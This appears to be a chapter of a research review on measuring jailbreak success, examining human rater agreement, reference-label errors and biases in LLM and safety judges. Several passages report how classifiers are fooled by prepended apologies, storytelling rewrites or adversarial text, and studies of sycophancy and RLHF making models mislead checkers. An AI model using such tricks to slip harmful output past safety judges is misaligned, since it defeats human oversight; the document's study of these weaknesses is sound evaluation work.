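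People can agree on the verdict while disagreeing about its parts. One reviewer might give the gingerbread reply a 2 for legitimization, because the chatbot hands over a secret recipe as if it were routine, and a 1 for enablement, because anyone could guess the ingredients. Another might reverse the two scores. Both would call the reply a violation, but for different reasons. A disagreement between 0 and 1 on either scale would not affect the verdict. The high agreement figure is therefore reassuring for anyone who needs only the verdict, but it doesn't show that the reviewers understood the rubric in the same way.

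### Missing expertise and tired raters

Raters who lack subject knowledge can't tell whether a detailed answer is correct, as Wan and colleagues noticed while labelling. An annotator who programs can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible. If nobody in the group has the relevant knowledge, the raters will all tend to accept the same false answers, so their agreement will be high even though the reference labels overstate the success rate.

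This matters less when raters only have to recognise an attempt, as they did for Mazeika and colleagues and for Schwinn and colleagues. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure usefulness, but they deliberately chose requests easy enough for non-experts to check the answers. Their labels therefore provide little evidence of how well people, or judges, assess specialist help.

Fatigue is harder to detect. One person labelled all 1,040 responses for Wan and colleagues, and with only one label per response, the data can't show whether that person became less careful towards the end. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed their reviewers' emotions after ten tasks and found little distress, but people can feel fine and still read carelessly. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents that browse the web, describes two sensible precautions: the annotators had no time limit, and they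 saw the runs in random order. Random order stops tired mistakes from falling mainly on whichever system comes last, though it doesn't prevent them.

Researchers who label their own experiments may also favour the results they hope for. As a precaution, the annotators in that benchmark, some of whom were authors, did not know which system had produced each run. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), two authors also independently labelled 2,000 responses without knowing which attack or model had produced them.

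### Different views of harm

Some disagreements remain even when both raters have read carefully and know the subject. Wan and colleagues describe a model that was asked for fake news and replied with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it was false. One reader may think the model did what the user asked, while another may think the joke could harm nobody. Wan and colleagues settle such cases by the severity of the request, though another team could reasonably choose a different rule. Under their guideline, a response about weapons or hacking counts as a successful jailbreak if it gives steps, even ones that would not work, but fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm.

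A shared guideline can produce close agreement even on sensitive material. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), annotators judged responses in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, with no consistent drop outside English. The annotators disagreed about harmful content in only 2.5% to 4.7% of cases, depending on the language, and somewhat more often about how helpful or comprehensible a response was. Their perfect agreement on refusals deserves less weight, because a program had flagged the refusals first and people who start from the same flags can easily leave the same errors uncorrected.

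Agreement within a small team is also weak evidence that other people would agree with the team. Differences between groups are hard to study with the usual three or five raters, because one person's opinion can't be separated from their group's. Ganguli and colleagues had a much larger pool of attackers, whose self-ratings were the study's first measure of success. But of the 115 who completed a demographic survey, 94 were white, 10 were Black and three were Asian, which is too uneven for a useful comparison.

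The DICES dataset (Aroyo et al., 2023) lets researchers measure how safety judgements differ between groups of raters. In one part of it, 123 raters in the United States, recruited for a balance of backgrounds, all labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations. That is enough labels to calculate what share of each group considers a conversation unsafe and to check whether groups differ by more than chance would explain. The conversations come from ordinary safety testing rather than modern jailbreaks, so the size of any difference may not carry over to jailbreaks, but the same design would work there.

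### What majority voting removes and keeps

Majority voting works well against independent slips. Suppose three raters each mislabel 10% of responses at random. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same response, which happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8% of the time. With five raters it falls to 0.9%.

Majority voting does not correct mistakes that the raters share. Suppose 5% of responses contain falsehoods that all three raters miss, and each rater independently misjudges 10% of the rest. The majority will be wrong on the whole 5%, plus 2.8% of the remaining 95%, for a total of about 7.7%. Adding raters would bring the error rate down towards 5%, but not below it unless enough of them recognized the falsehoods to form a majority. Agreement statistics would not reveal these shared errors, because the raters are unanimous on the responses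 that fooled them.

Majority voting also discards minority judgements that are not mistakes. If 30% of people would consider a response harmful, a panel of three drawn at random will label it safe about 78% of the time, and either label hides the division of opinion. If most of the 30% belong to the group that the response insults, a "safe" label goes against the view of the people best placed to judge the harm. Researchers can keep this information by publishing the individual labels or by replacing the single verdict with the share of raters who chose "harmful".

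Annotators can resolve disagreements by discussion instead of voting. In *Who Pays the Price?*, they labelled each run separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. A rater who has noticed something the others missed can then persuade them instead of being outvoted, but a confident rater may also persuade the others of something false.

### When the reference label is wrong

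Errors in the reference labels distort every measure of a judge's accuracy. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacks succeed and a judge labels every response correctly, but the human raters mislabel 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures.

| | Reference label: successful | Reference label: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect judge: successful** | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| **Perfect judge: failed** | 40 | 760 | 800 |
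| **Total** | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the reference on 950 responses, so it appears to be 95% accurate. Its apparent sensitivity is only 83% (190 of 230), because the raters labelled 40 failures as successes. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the judge misses about one success in six, and would report a human-labelled success rate of 23% when the true rate is 20%. If only 5% of the attacks had succeeded, half of the successes in the reference would be rating errors, and the perfect judge would appear to miss them.

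Shared errors instead raise a judge's apparent accuracy. Suppose the raters make the same 50 errors on the same 1,000 responses, but the judge is wrong on 100, so its true accuracy is 90%. If its errors are independent of the raters', about five will coincide with theirs, and the judge will appear to be about 86% accurate. If all 50 rating errors are among the judge's 100, the judge and the raters will disagree on only 50 responses, and the judge will appear to be 95% accurate, the same as the perfect judge.

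Judges and people can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Both may lack the knowledge to spot a false answer or may favour a long or confident one, and in Gao's study an opening refusal twice misled a human annotator, as it had the judges. The way researchers build a judge can add to the problem. Mazeika and colleagues adjusted their instructions to GPT-4 until its labels agreed well with the human majority, then trained HarmBench's classifier to imitate GPT-4. They reported 93.2% agreement for the classifier on the same human-labelled set. Any bias the human raters shared would therefore count as accuracy at every stage.

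For this reason, a judge that agrees with human raters as often as they agree with one another is not necessarily as trustworthy as they are. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports this result for two language-model judges and three people on 80 items, and uses it to support treating the judges as a proxy for people. The judges may be very accurate. If each person is independently wrong 10% of the time, two people will agree on 82% of responses, while a perfect judge will agree with each of them on 90%. But judges that share the raters' common biases could produce the same pattern.

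Rechecking only the responses that a judge and a human labelled differently misses the errors they share. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the team relabelled every such response without looking at the earlier labels, and then settled each case. This can correct a rater's careless mistakes or reveal a faulty judge. To find shared errors, researchers would also need to recheck a random sample of the responses on which the two agreed, preferably with raters who have expertise the first group lacked.

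Researchers can avoid relying on raters' opinions by constructing responses whose correct labels they already know. Yan and colleagues did this with invented facts, so a judge that accepted one was wrong even if a human had accepted it too.

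## What preference labels reveal about biased judgement

Agreement figures can't reveal biases that raters share. Much of what researchers know about these biases comes from preference labels and from human and model ratings of ordinary chatbot answers.

### From a choice to a score

Some preference labels come from members of the public. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a website, Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for one answer. The site then reveals which chatbots they were. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. Developers also pay crowdworkers to choose between responses, or use a language model as the rater.

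People can't rate every response a chatbot writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict their choices. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two scores. With an added term for an artifact, it reads

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + b(a_A − a_B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

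Here σ is the logistic function, q is a response's quality, a is how much of an artifact (such as confident wording) the response contains, and b is how strongly raters favour that artifact, which is zero for an unbiased rater.

Suppose the bakery's chatbot has two equally good answers to a customer's question about opening hours, but answer A sounds more confident than answer B. If b(a_A − a_B) is 0.8, raters prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%, when it should be 50%. The table shows the effect of the same bias when the answers differ in quality.

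| A's lead in quality | No bias | Bias of 0.8 towards A | Bias of 0.8 towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 55% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 96% |

The judge's bias can decide the vote when the two responses are close in quality, but it moves the result by only a point or two when A is far better.

A reward model learns from the votes alone. Training adjusts its scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, and a 69% share of the votes implies a score gap of 0.8 whether the winning response was better or only sounded more confident. The reward model therefore learns q + b·a, which includes the bias. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly, so the chatbot may learn to sound confident if that is easier than being right.

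Researchers who study the votes face the same ambiguity. To separate bias from quality, they have to change the artifact while keeping quality the same, or use questions with known answers.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write how-to guides, news summaries and product descriptions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative, to sound cautious and unsure, or to use simpler or more complex language. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained factual errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Since a change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes, Hosking and colleagues checked a subset of 300 responses themselves. These are the shares of responses marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

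| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Authoritative responses had about twice the error rate of cautious ones, but the crowdworkers flagged errors in them less than a third as often. The researchers' percentages come from small samples and are consistent with 14 errors in 57 authoritative responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about 15% to 37% and 6% to 25%. The crowdworkers' rate for authoritative responses, 2.2%, is far below the first interval, while their rate for cautious responses, 7.1%, is inside the second. This is good evidence that the crowdworkers missed errors in authoritative responses, although Hosking and colleagues concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

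This finding is more relevant to jailbreak labelling than most preference research is, because the crowdworkers answered a yes-or-no question about each response. If jailbreak raters behave the same way, a study that counts only useful answers as successes will overstate how often attacks succeed against a model that states falsehoods confidently.

A rater's impression of a response on one criterion can also affect their ratings on others. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses to a different request as an attention check. The workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though irrelevance doesn't make a statement false. A jailbreak rater who finds a response rambling could likewise underrate its harmful detail.

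### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether preference labels reward sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of a dataset published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic model much like the one above, with a weight for each feature and no separate term for quality. It predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

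Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters preferred, although they also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raising that chance from 50% to 56% takes a bias term of only 0.24, less than a third of the 0.8 in the example. The real effect could be somewhat larger, because the statistical method pulls every weight towards zero and GPT-4 will have mislabelled some features. It could also be smaller, if responses that agree with the user are better in ways that the 23 features don't cover.

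In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions, so they knew which responses were true. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a persuasive response endorsing the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the false response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

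The false responses were unusually persuasive, since a preference model had picked each one from 4,096 drafts. The users who held the misconception were not the crowdworkers judging the responses, so the crowdworkers' mistakes show that the responses persuaded them rather than flattered them.

Later work suggests that the bias towards agreement is smaller and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's dataset and two others, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the gap varied between datasets. The largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so some of what looked like bias was probably a preference for better answers.

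Sycophancy seems the least likely of the biases in this literature to carry over to jailbreak labels, because the person or model labelling a response did not make the request and usually has no stated opinion for the response to match.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

If raters miss certain kinds of error, training on their judgements could produce more of those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people check outputs from two models, each before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. None of the checkers knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

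RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work more often. On questions that the story model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For wrong programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the increase. The freelancers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

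Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the training program cut the stories so short that some 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the story. The model answering the questions therefore had little chance to learn to be right, but it could learn to be persuasive. With full stories, a newer base model and some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues told them that withholding information from the reward model was deliberate, because real raters can't check everything either.

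The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. When they used the shortened stories again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The shortened stories therefore can't fully explain the original result.

We think the study is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is still good evidence that raters' error rates depend on which model's answers they are checking, because the critique does not dispute the human labels. The same raters, with the same time limit, accepted 41% of one model's wrong answers and 65% of another's. Jailbreak researchers who measure their raters' error rates on one model therefore can't safely assume the same rates for another.

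### Position and length

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Two tests they ran on GPT-4 and two other models from that period show how judges can go wrong despite good overall agreement.

To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and each judge compared every pair in both orders. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original, which made each answer longer without adding information. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

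| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever answer came first | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 21 of 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 21 of 23 |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 2 of 23 |

The position-bias figures come from near-ties, where the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that any bias has the most effect, so they would be lower for answers that clearly differ in quality. Position bias is also fairly easy to control. Zheng and colleagues ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and record a win only if the same answer wins both times.

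Length bias is harder to isolate because longer answers are often better. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which describes a tool for examining evaluation data, reanalysed the labels that Zheng and colleagues had published. Both the human experts and GPT-4 preferred the longer answer much more often. That could be a bias towards length, or the better chatbots may have written longer answers. The test with padded lists avoids this problem because repeating a list doesn't improve an answer, but it used only 23 answers.

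*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) controlled length differently, by telling models arguing a case to use 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Longer arguments tended to win, although they also had room for more evidence. Hosking and colleagues found that people's quality ratings also rose with length, until the responses became repetitive.

Two papers from 2026 still find length bias, despite GPT-4's near-perfect result on the padded lists. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images as well as text. A wordier version of the same answer swayed these models more easily than a change of order did, and their resistance to position bias varied widely. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned to one provider's models may not work on another's, and a researcher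 who changes judges has to test for length bias again.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the other two also favoured some rival models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the bias was real.

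Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, compared summaries that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people wrote for 2,000 news articles. Each model judged its own summaries against the others, seeing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged each judge's confidence over the two orders.

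Their evidence for self-preference doesn't depend on human labels. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs of summaries, one from each model. If they shared a standard of quality and GPT-4 preferred its own summaries with an average confidence of 0.6, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own with a confidence of 0.4, so the two figures would add up to 1. In the experiment they added up to more than 1 for every pair of models, so on some articles both judges must have preferred their own work. This shows that each judge had a different standard, which favoured its own writing. It doesn't show how much of either judge's preference was undeserved, because nobody measured the quality of the summaries independently.

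Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models preferred their own summaries because they recognized their own writing. Training a model to recognize its own summaries strengthened its preference for them. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also preferred a summary they hadn't written when the prompt falsely said it was theirs. Neither result establishes the cause, but the second shows that a claim about authorship can sway a judge even when the text stays the same.

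They also had the models rate summaries one at a time from 1 to 5, which is closer to how jailbreak judges work. Llama 2 gave similar ratings to every source, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of favouring their own summaries. *MM-JudgeBias* reports the same tendency in the ratings three newer models gave to their own and each other's answers.

### Style over substance

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied how judges weigh different criteria. They used a popular benchmark in which a judge compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed rival, and asked the judge to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness and give an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between chatbots' overall scores and their scores on each criterion was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727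 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

Most of the chatbots had nearly identical safety scores, so safety can't explain much of the difference in their overall scores, even if the judges cared about it. The correlation of 0.999 between style and overall scores also suggests that the judges may have treated "style" as another name for overall quality. These results therefore don't show that judges care about style and little else.

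Feuer and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because it changed the answers directly. They altered the best-scoring chatbot's answers in one respect at a time. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the chatbot's score by 13%. Compressing the answers while keeping their factual claims lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because one wrong fact is a smaller change than a new tone throughout. Still, the judge penalized sarcasm far more than factual error, although a rude correct answer would usually serve a user better than a polite wrong one.

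Yan and colleagues' jailbreak judges also seemed to respond mainly to tone, so tone may well bias both kinds of judging. In the chatbot benchmark, though, the judge rewarded the tone expected of a helpful assistant rather than the tone of a harmful answer.

### From preferences to jailbreak labels

A judge's bias towards the first or second response in a pair can't affect an attack success rate calculated from single responses, however badly the judge does on Zheng and colleagues' test for position bias.

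Length, tone and authorship are properties of a single response, so they can affect its score. The effect may be smaller than in a comparison, as Tripathi and colleagues found when they rewrote answers to be wordier or more assertive. But under pointwise judging, a habit shared by all of a model's responses could shift its whole success rate without affecting comparisons between those responses. Suppose a chatbot ends every answer with a long recap. When a judge compares two of its answers, a_A − a_B is zero and the recaps cancel. When the judge scores each answer by itself, every score may rise, and answers that were just below the cut-off would then count as successes.

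The direction of the shift depends on what the judge rates. Suppose GPT-4 favours its own writing and researchers use it to judge attacks on GPT-4. If it rates how specific and convincing a response is, the bias should raise the score and with it the success rate. But if it has to decide whether the response is harmful, a favourable impression could lead it to label the response safe. We can't determine which will happen from experiments on summaries.

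Preference labels also have no zero point. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves every preference probability unchanged. A rater who prefers A to B may be choosing between two refusals or between two successful jailbreaks. To turn preferences into jailbreak labels, somebody would have to decide separately how harmful a response must be to count as a jailbreak.

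The most basic difference is that an overall preference mixes helpfulness with safety. On an ordinary question, a helpful answer is usually also a safe one. On a request that the model should refuse, a more helpful answer is less safe. Suppose the chatbot refuses to give the gingerbread recipe in response A and gives it in full in response B. B leads by 2 points on helpfulness, and A leads by 2 points on safety. If raters weight helpfulness by 1.4 and safety by 1, B's overall lead is 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, and 69% of them will prefer it. The percentage was the same in the opening-hours example, where the responses were equally good but one sounded more confident. We can't tell from the votes alone whether raters were swayed by wording or knew that B broke the rules and liked it anyway.

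The data behind these studies contain little information about harm. Sharma and colleagues analysed only the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, and Anthropic used human judgements of helpfulness but AI judgements of harmlessness for Claude 2's preference model. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 responses and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other error, and much more than factual errors. Fewer than 1% of the responses contained harmful content, too few to show how raters would weigh it.

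A reward model trained on such ratings would learn that refusals are bad but almost nothing about when they are right. Even if it predicted the raters' preferences perfectly, its scores would be a poor substitute for harm labels. Researchers can avoid mixing safety with general preference by asking which response is safer instead of which is better, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did when they tested whether apologies and other artifacts also sway judgements of safety.

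## Whether safety judges show the same biases

Asking a judge only about safety does not stop wording from swaying it, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found. Their 2,303 pairs of responses came from five models answering 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit material, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Trained safety annotators chose the safer response in each pair. The 1,152 pairs about child sexual abuse, half of the set, had two labels each, and the rest had three. The eleven judges, from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families, then compared the responses with and without five artifacts:

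- **Apology:** a sentence at the start apologises and declines to respond, and the original response follows unchanged.
- **Fake source:** the response credits Wikipedia and academic research and ends with an invented reference.
- **Closing offer:** the response ends by asking whether the user needs help with anything else.
- **Length:** a language model rewords the response to make it longer without adding information.
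- **Position:** the two responses swap places in the judge's prompt.

### The tie test and the win-rate test

In the tie test, the judge compares a response with an altered copy. Suppose a bakery's chatbot leaks the gingerbread recipe, and the copy adds an apology at the start. Both responses leak the recipe, so the judge should answer "tie". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge calls the altered copy safer, minus the percentage in which it calls the original safer. A judge that always answers "tie" scores 0, and one that always calls the altered copy safer scores 100.

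The win-rate test is closer to how developers use judges. The judge compares responses from two models, and each model's win rate is the share of pairs it wins. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an artifact to all of one model's responses, measured how far its win rate moved, did the same for the other model, and averaged the two shifts. When they tested anything other than position, they ran each pair in both orders to cancel position bias.

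Each table cell gives the tie-test score, followed by the shift in win rate in percentage points. For position, a positive number means the judge favours the first response.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Apology | Position | Fake source | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 66 / 6 | 9 / 18 | −19 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 48 / 12 | 64 / 4 | 2 / −1 | 1 / 0 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 / 1 | 0 / 13 | −2 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
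| Command R | 62% | −49 / −8 | −36 / 0 | −48 / −8 | 8 / −1 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | 39 / 1 | 0 / −12 | −3 / −5 | −5 / −1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 40 / 5 | 1 / −1 | −9 / −5 | −22 / −2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 46 / 4 | −1 / −16 | −4 / 0 | −5 / 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | 67 / 10 | −11 / −29 | −16 / −5 | −12 / −1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 97 / 15 | 5 / −4 | −10 / −3 | −25 / −1 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 83 / 13 | 0 / −15 | −4 / −7 | −14 / −1 |
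| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 76 / 12 | 1 / −23 | −7 / −5 | −9 / −1 |

In the tie test, where two responses were identical except for an added apology, GPT-4 Turbo nearly always judged the one with the apology safer. The same apology raised a model's win rate by only 15 points. Because the apology is the only difference in the tie test, any weight the judge gives it decides the verdict. In the win-rate test, one response is often clearly safer, and the apology can change the verdict only when the two are close, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Win rate also has less room to rise, because a model that already wins half of its pairs can gain at most 50 points.

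An error of fifteen percentage points is still large. If two equally safe models would otherwise each win half of their comparisons, one that habitually apologises could win 65%.

Position bias was often larger in the win-rate test than in the tie test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest this is because judges easily recognise two identical responses and call them a tie, but when the responses differ, a tie is harder to justify and the order can sway the choice. Position bias cannot affect pointwise judging, so the effect of apologies is more worrying for jailbreak measurement.

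### Results that ran against expectation

Length had little effect, changing a model's win rate by no more than 2 points under any judge. In the tie test, most of the judges that reacted to length preferred the shorter version. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the difference from earlier studies to keeping the meaning of each response fixed. In ordinary data, a response's length can help indicate whether it is harmful. In *CAREBench*, a benchmark of child-safety risks, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that unacceptable responses were generally longer than acceptable ones, whether parents or automated judges labelled them.

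Judges also tended to mark down answers with fake sources, although safe answers about misinformation often cite real ones. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant leave the reason open. The judges may have recognised that the reference was invented, in which case they were penalising a falsehood rather than showing a bias. The closing offer changed no win rate by more than 2 points.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. In the win-rate test, order affected the larger Llama, Command and Mistral models more than the smaller ones, but it affected the smaller Claude and GPT-4o models more. An apology affected the smaller model more in most families, but it affected GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini nearly equally.

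Agreement with human labels didn't predict robustness either. Command R Plus and Command R each agreed with the labels 62% of the time, but in the tie test Command R Plus stayed within 2 points of zero on every artifact, while Command R moved by 36 to 49 points on three of them. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, 71%, but scored 66 for the apology. If most safe responses in a labelled set begin with an apology, a judge can agree with the labels by looking for apologies, and nobody could tell this from the agreement rate alone.

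The agreement figures probably understate how well the judges assessed safety. The annotators were encouraged to choose the better-quality response when two were equally safe, but the judges were instructed to call a tie. Agreement also varied by subject, with the best judge reaching 78% on child sexual abuse and none reaching 60% on self-harm.

### Repeated runs and juries

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same comparison. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant set every judge to temperature 0, which should make a model choose its most probable answer each time, and ran the same comparisons again. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, Llama 3 70B changed 4.2%, and GPT-4o changed 3.1%. The other eight judges changed between 0% and 1.6%. One cause is that a server processes requests in varying batches and may run slightly different calculations each time. These small differences can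 reverse a verdict when the judge rates both responses as about equally safe.

Most of these reversals cancelled out. No judge's overall win rates changed by more than 0.6 points between runs, so this noise can't explain a 15-point shift. It could still affect comparisons between models with very close scores, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant recommend averaging several runs.

They also combined judges into juries that decide by majority vote. One jury consisted of the larger models, another of the smaller ones, and a third of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose the third partly because its members' biases could offset each other. Llama favoured the first response by 18 points, while Claude favoured the second by 16. This jury was the most robust of the three in both tests, and it agreed with people 70% of the time, about as often as the best single judge.

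Apologies and position still affected the jury's verdicts. As with human raters, a majority vote doesn't remove a shared bias, and nine of the eleven judges, including two of the jury's three members, favoured the apology in the tie test. The jury's results probably also overstate its performance somewhat, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant picked its members using the same tests on which they then evaluated it.

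### The same answers in three styles

To study how style affects pointwise judging, Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of their 100 test responses, 50 harmful and 50 safe, as a bullet-point list, as formal news and as a story. They ran the same four safety classifiers on the new versions and had people label them without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals on every list and story and on 99% of the news versions, so the rewriting hardly changed which responses people considered harmful.

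Changing the style of the responses changed which ones the classifiers labeled harmful. HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful responses (18 of 50) when they read like stories, up from 12% (6 of 50) in their original form. The table shows the attack success rate for the 100 responses implied by each classifier's published error rates. The rate is 50% by the original human labels.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
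|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 31% | 28% | 17% |
| LLaMA Guard | 54% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 55% | 54% | 54% | 47% |

The storytelling style lowered the measured rate for three classifiers and raised it slightly for LLaMA Guard, which flagged three more safe responses. WildGuard's rate fell from 55% to 47%, which is closer to the true rate, but only because its misses rose from one to six while its false alarms fell from six to three.

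With only 50 harmful responses, these figures are imprecise. Eiras and colleagues left out error bars because the judges ran at temperature 0, but that setting removes only variation between runs. A different sample of responses might have given different results. For HarmBench's classifier, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 6% to 24% on the original responses and about 24% to 50% on the stories.

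A paired comparison is more informative because both sets contain the same answers. In the case least favourable to finding an effect, all 18 of the HarmBench classifier's misses on the stories were new, and it caught all six responses it had missed before. Chance would produce a change at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time, so the effect on this classifier is probably real. WildGuard's increase from one miss to six could be chance. The experiment used only one rewriting model, so we don't know whether stories in another style would have the same effect.

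Eiras and colleagues also showed that text designed to fool judges could make some of them label every harmful response safe.

### Apologies in pointwise judging

An apology also sways some judges when they see only one response. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences to 600 responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful answers and half refusals, without changing the original text. Eight judges labelled each version. The main measure, the flip rate, is the share of a judge's correct labels that became wrong after the addition. Most of the judges also rescored unaltered responses, to show how often their labels changed without any edit.

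When a refusal preceded the harmful answers, GPT-4o mini changed 58 of its 291 correct "unsafe" labels to "safe", a flip rate of 19.9%. Its repeated verdicts on unaltered responses differed only 0.5% of the time. It also corrected two earlier misses, and the success rate it measured on these 300 harmful answers fell from 97% to 78%. Taking the majority of three verdicts on each altered response lowered the flip rate only to 18.2%, which shows that most errors were systematic.

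Other judges barely reacted, with flip rates of 0.7% for Qwen-Plus and 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude 3 Haiku had been among the judges most sensitive to apologies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, but the two results don't show how much Claude models improved, because one set of tests used pairs of responses and the other used single responses.

Purpose-built safety classifiers varied just as much in how often the additions flipped their correct labels. The refusal flipped 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct labels, and a sentence presenting the answer as university course material flipped 12.3%. None of the nine additions flipped more than 1.2% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a rate within that model's normal variation between runs.

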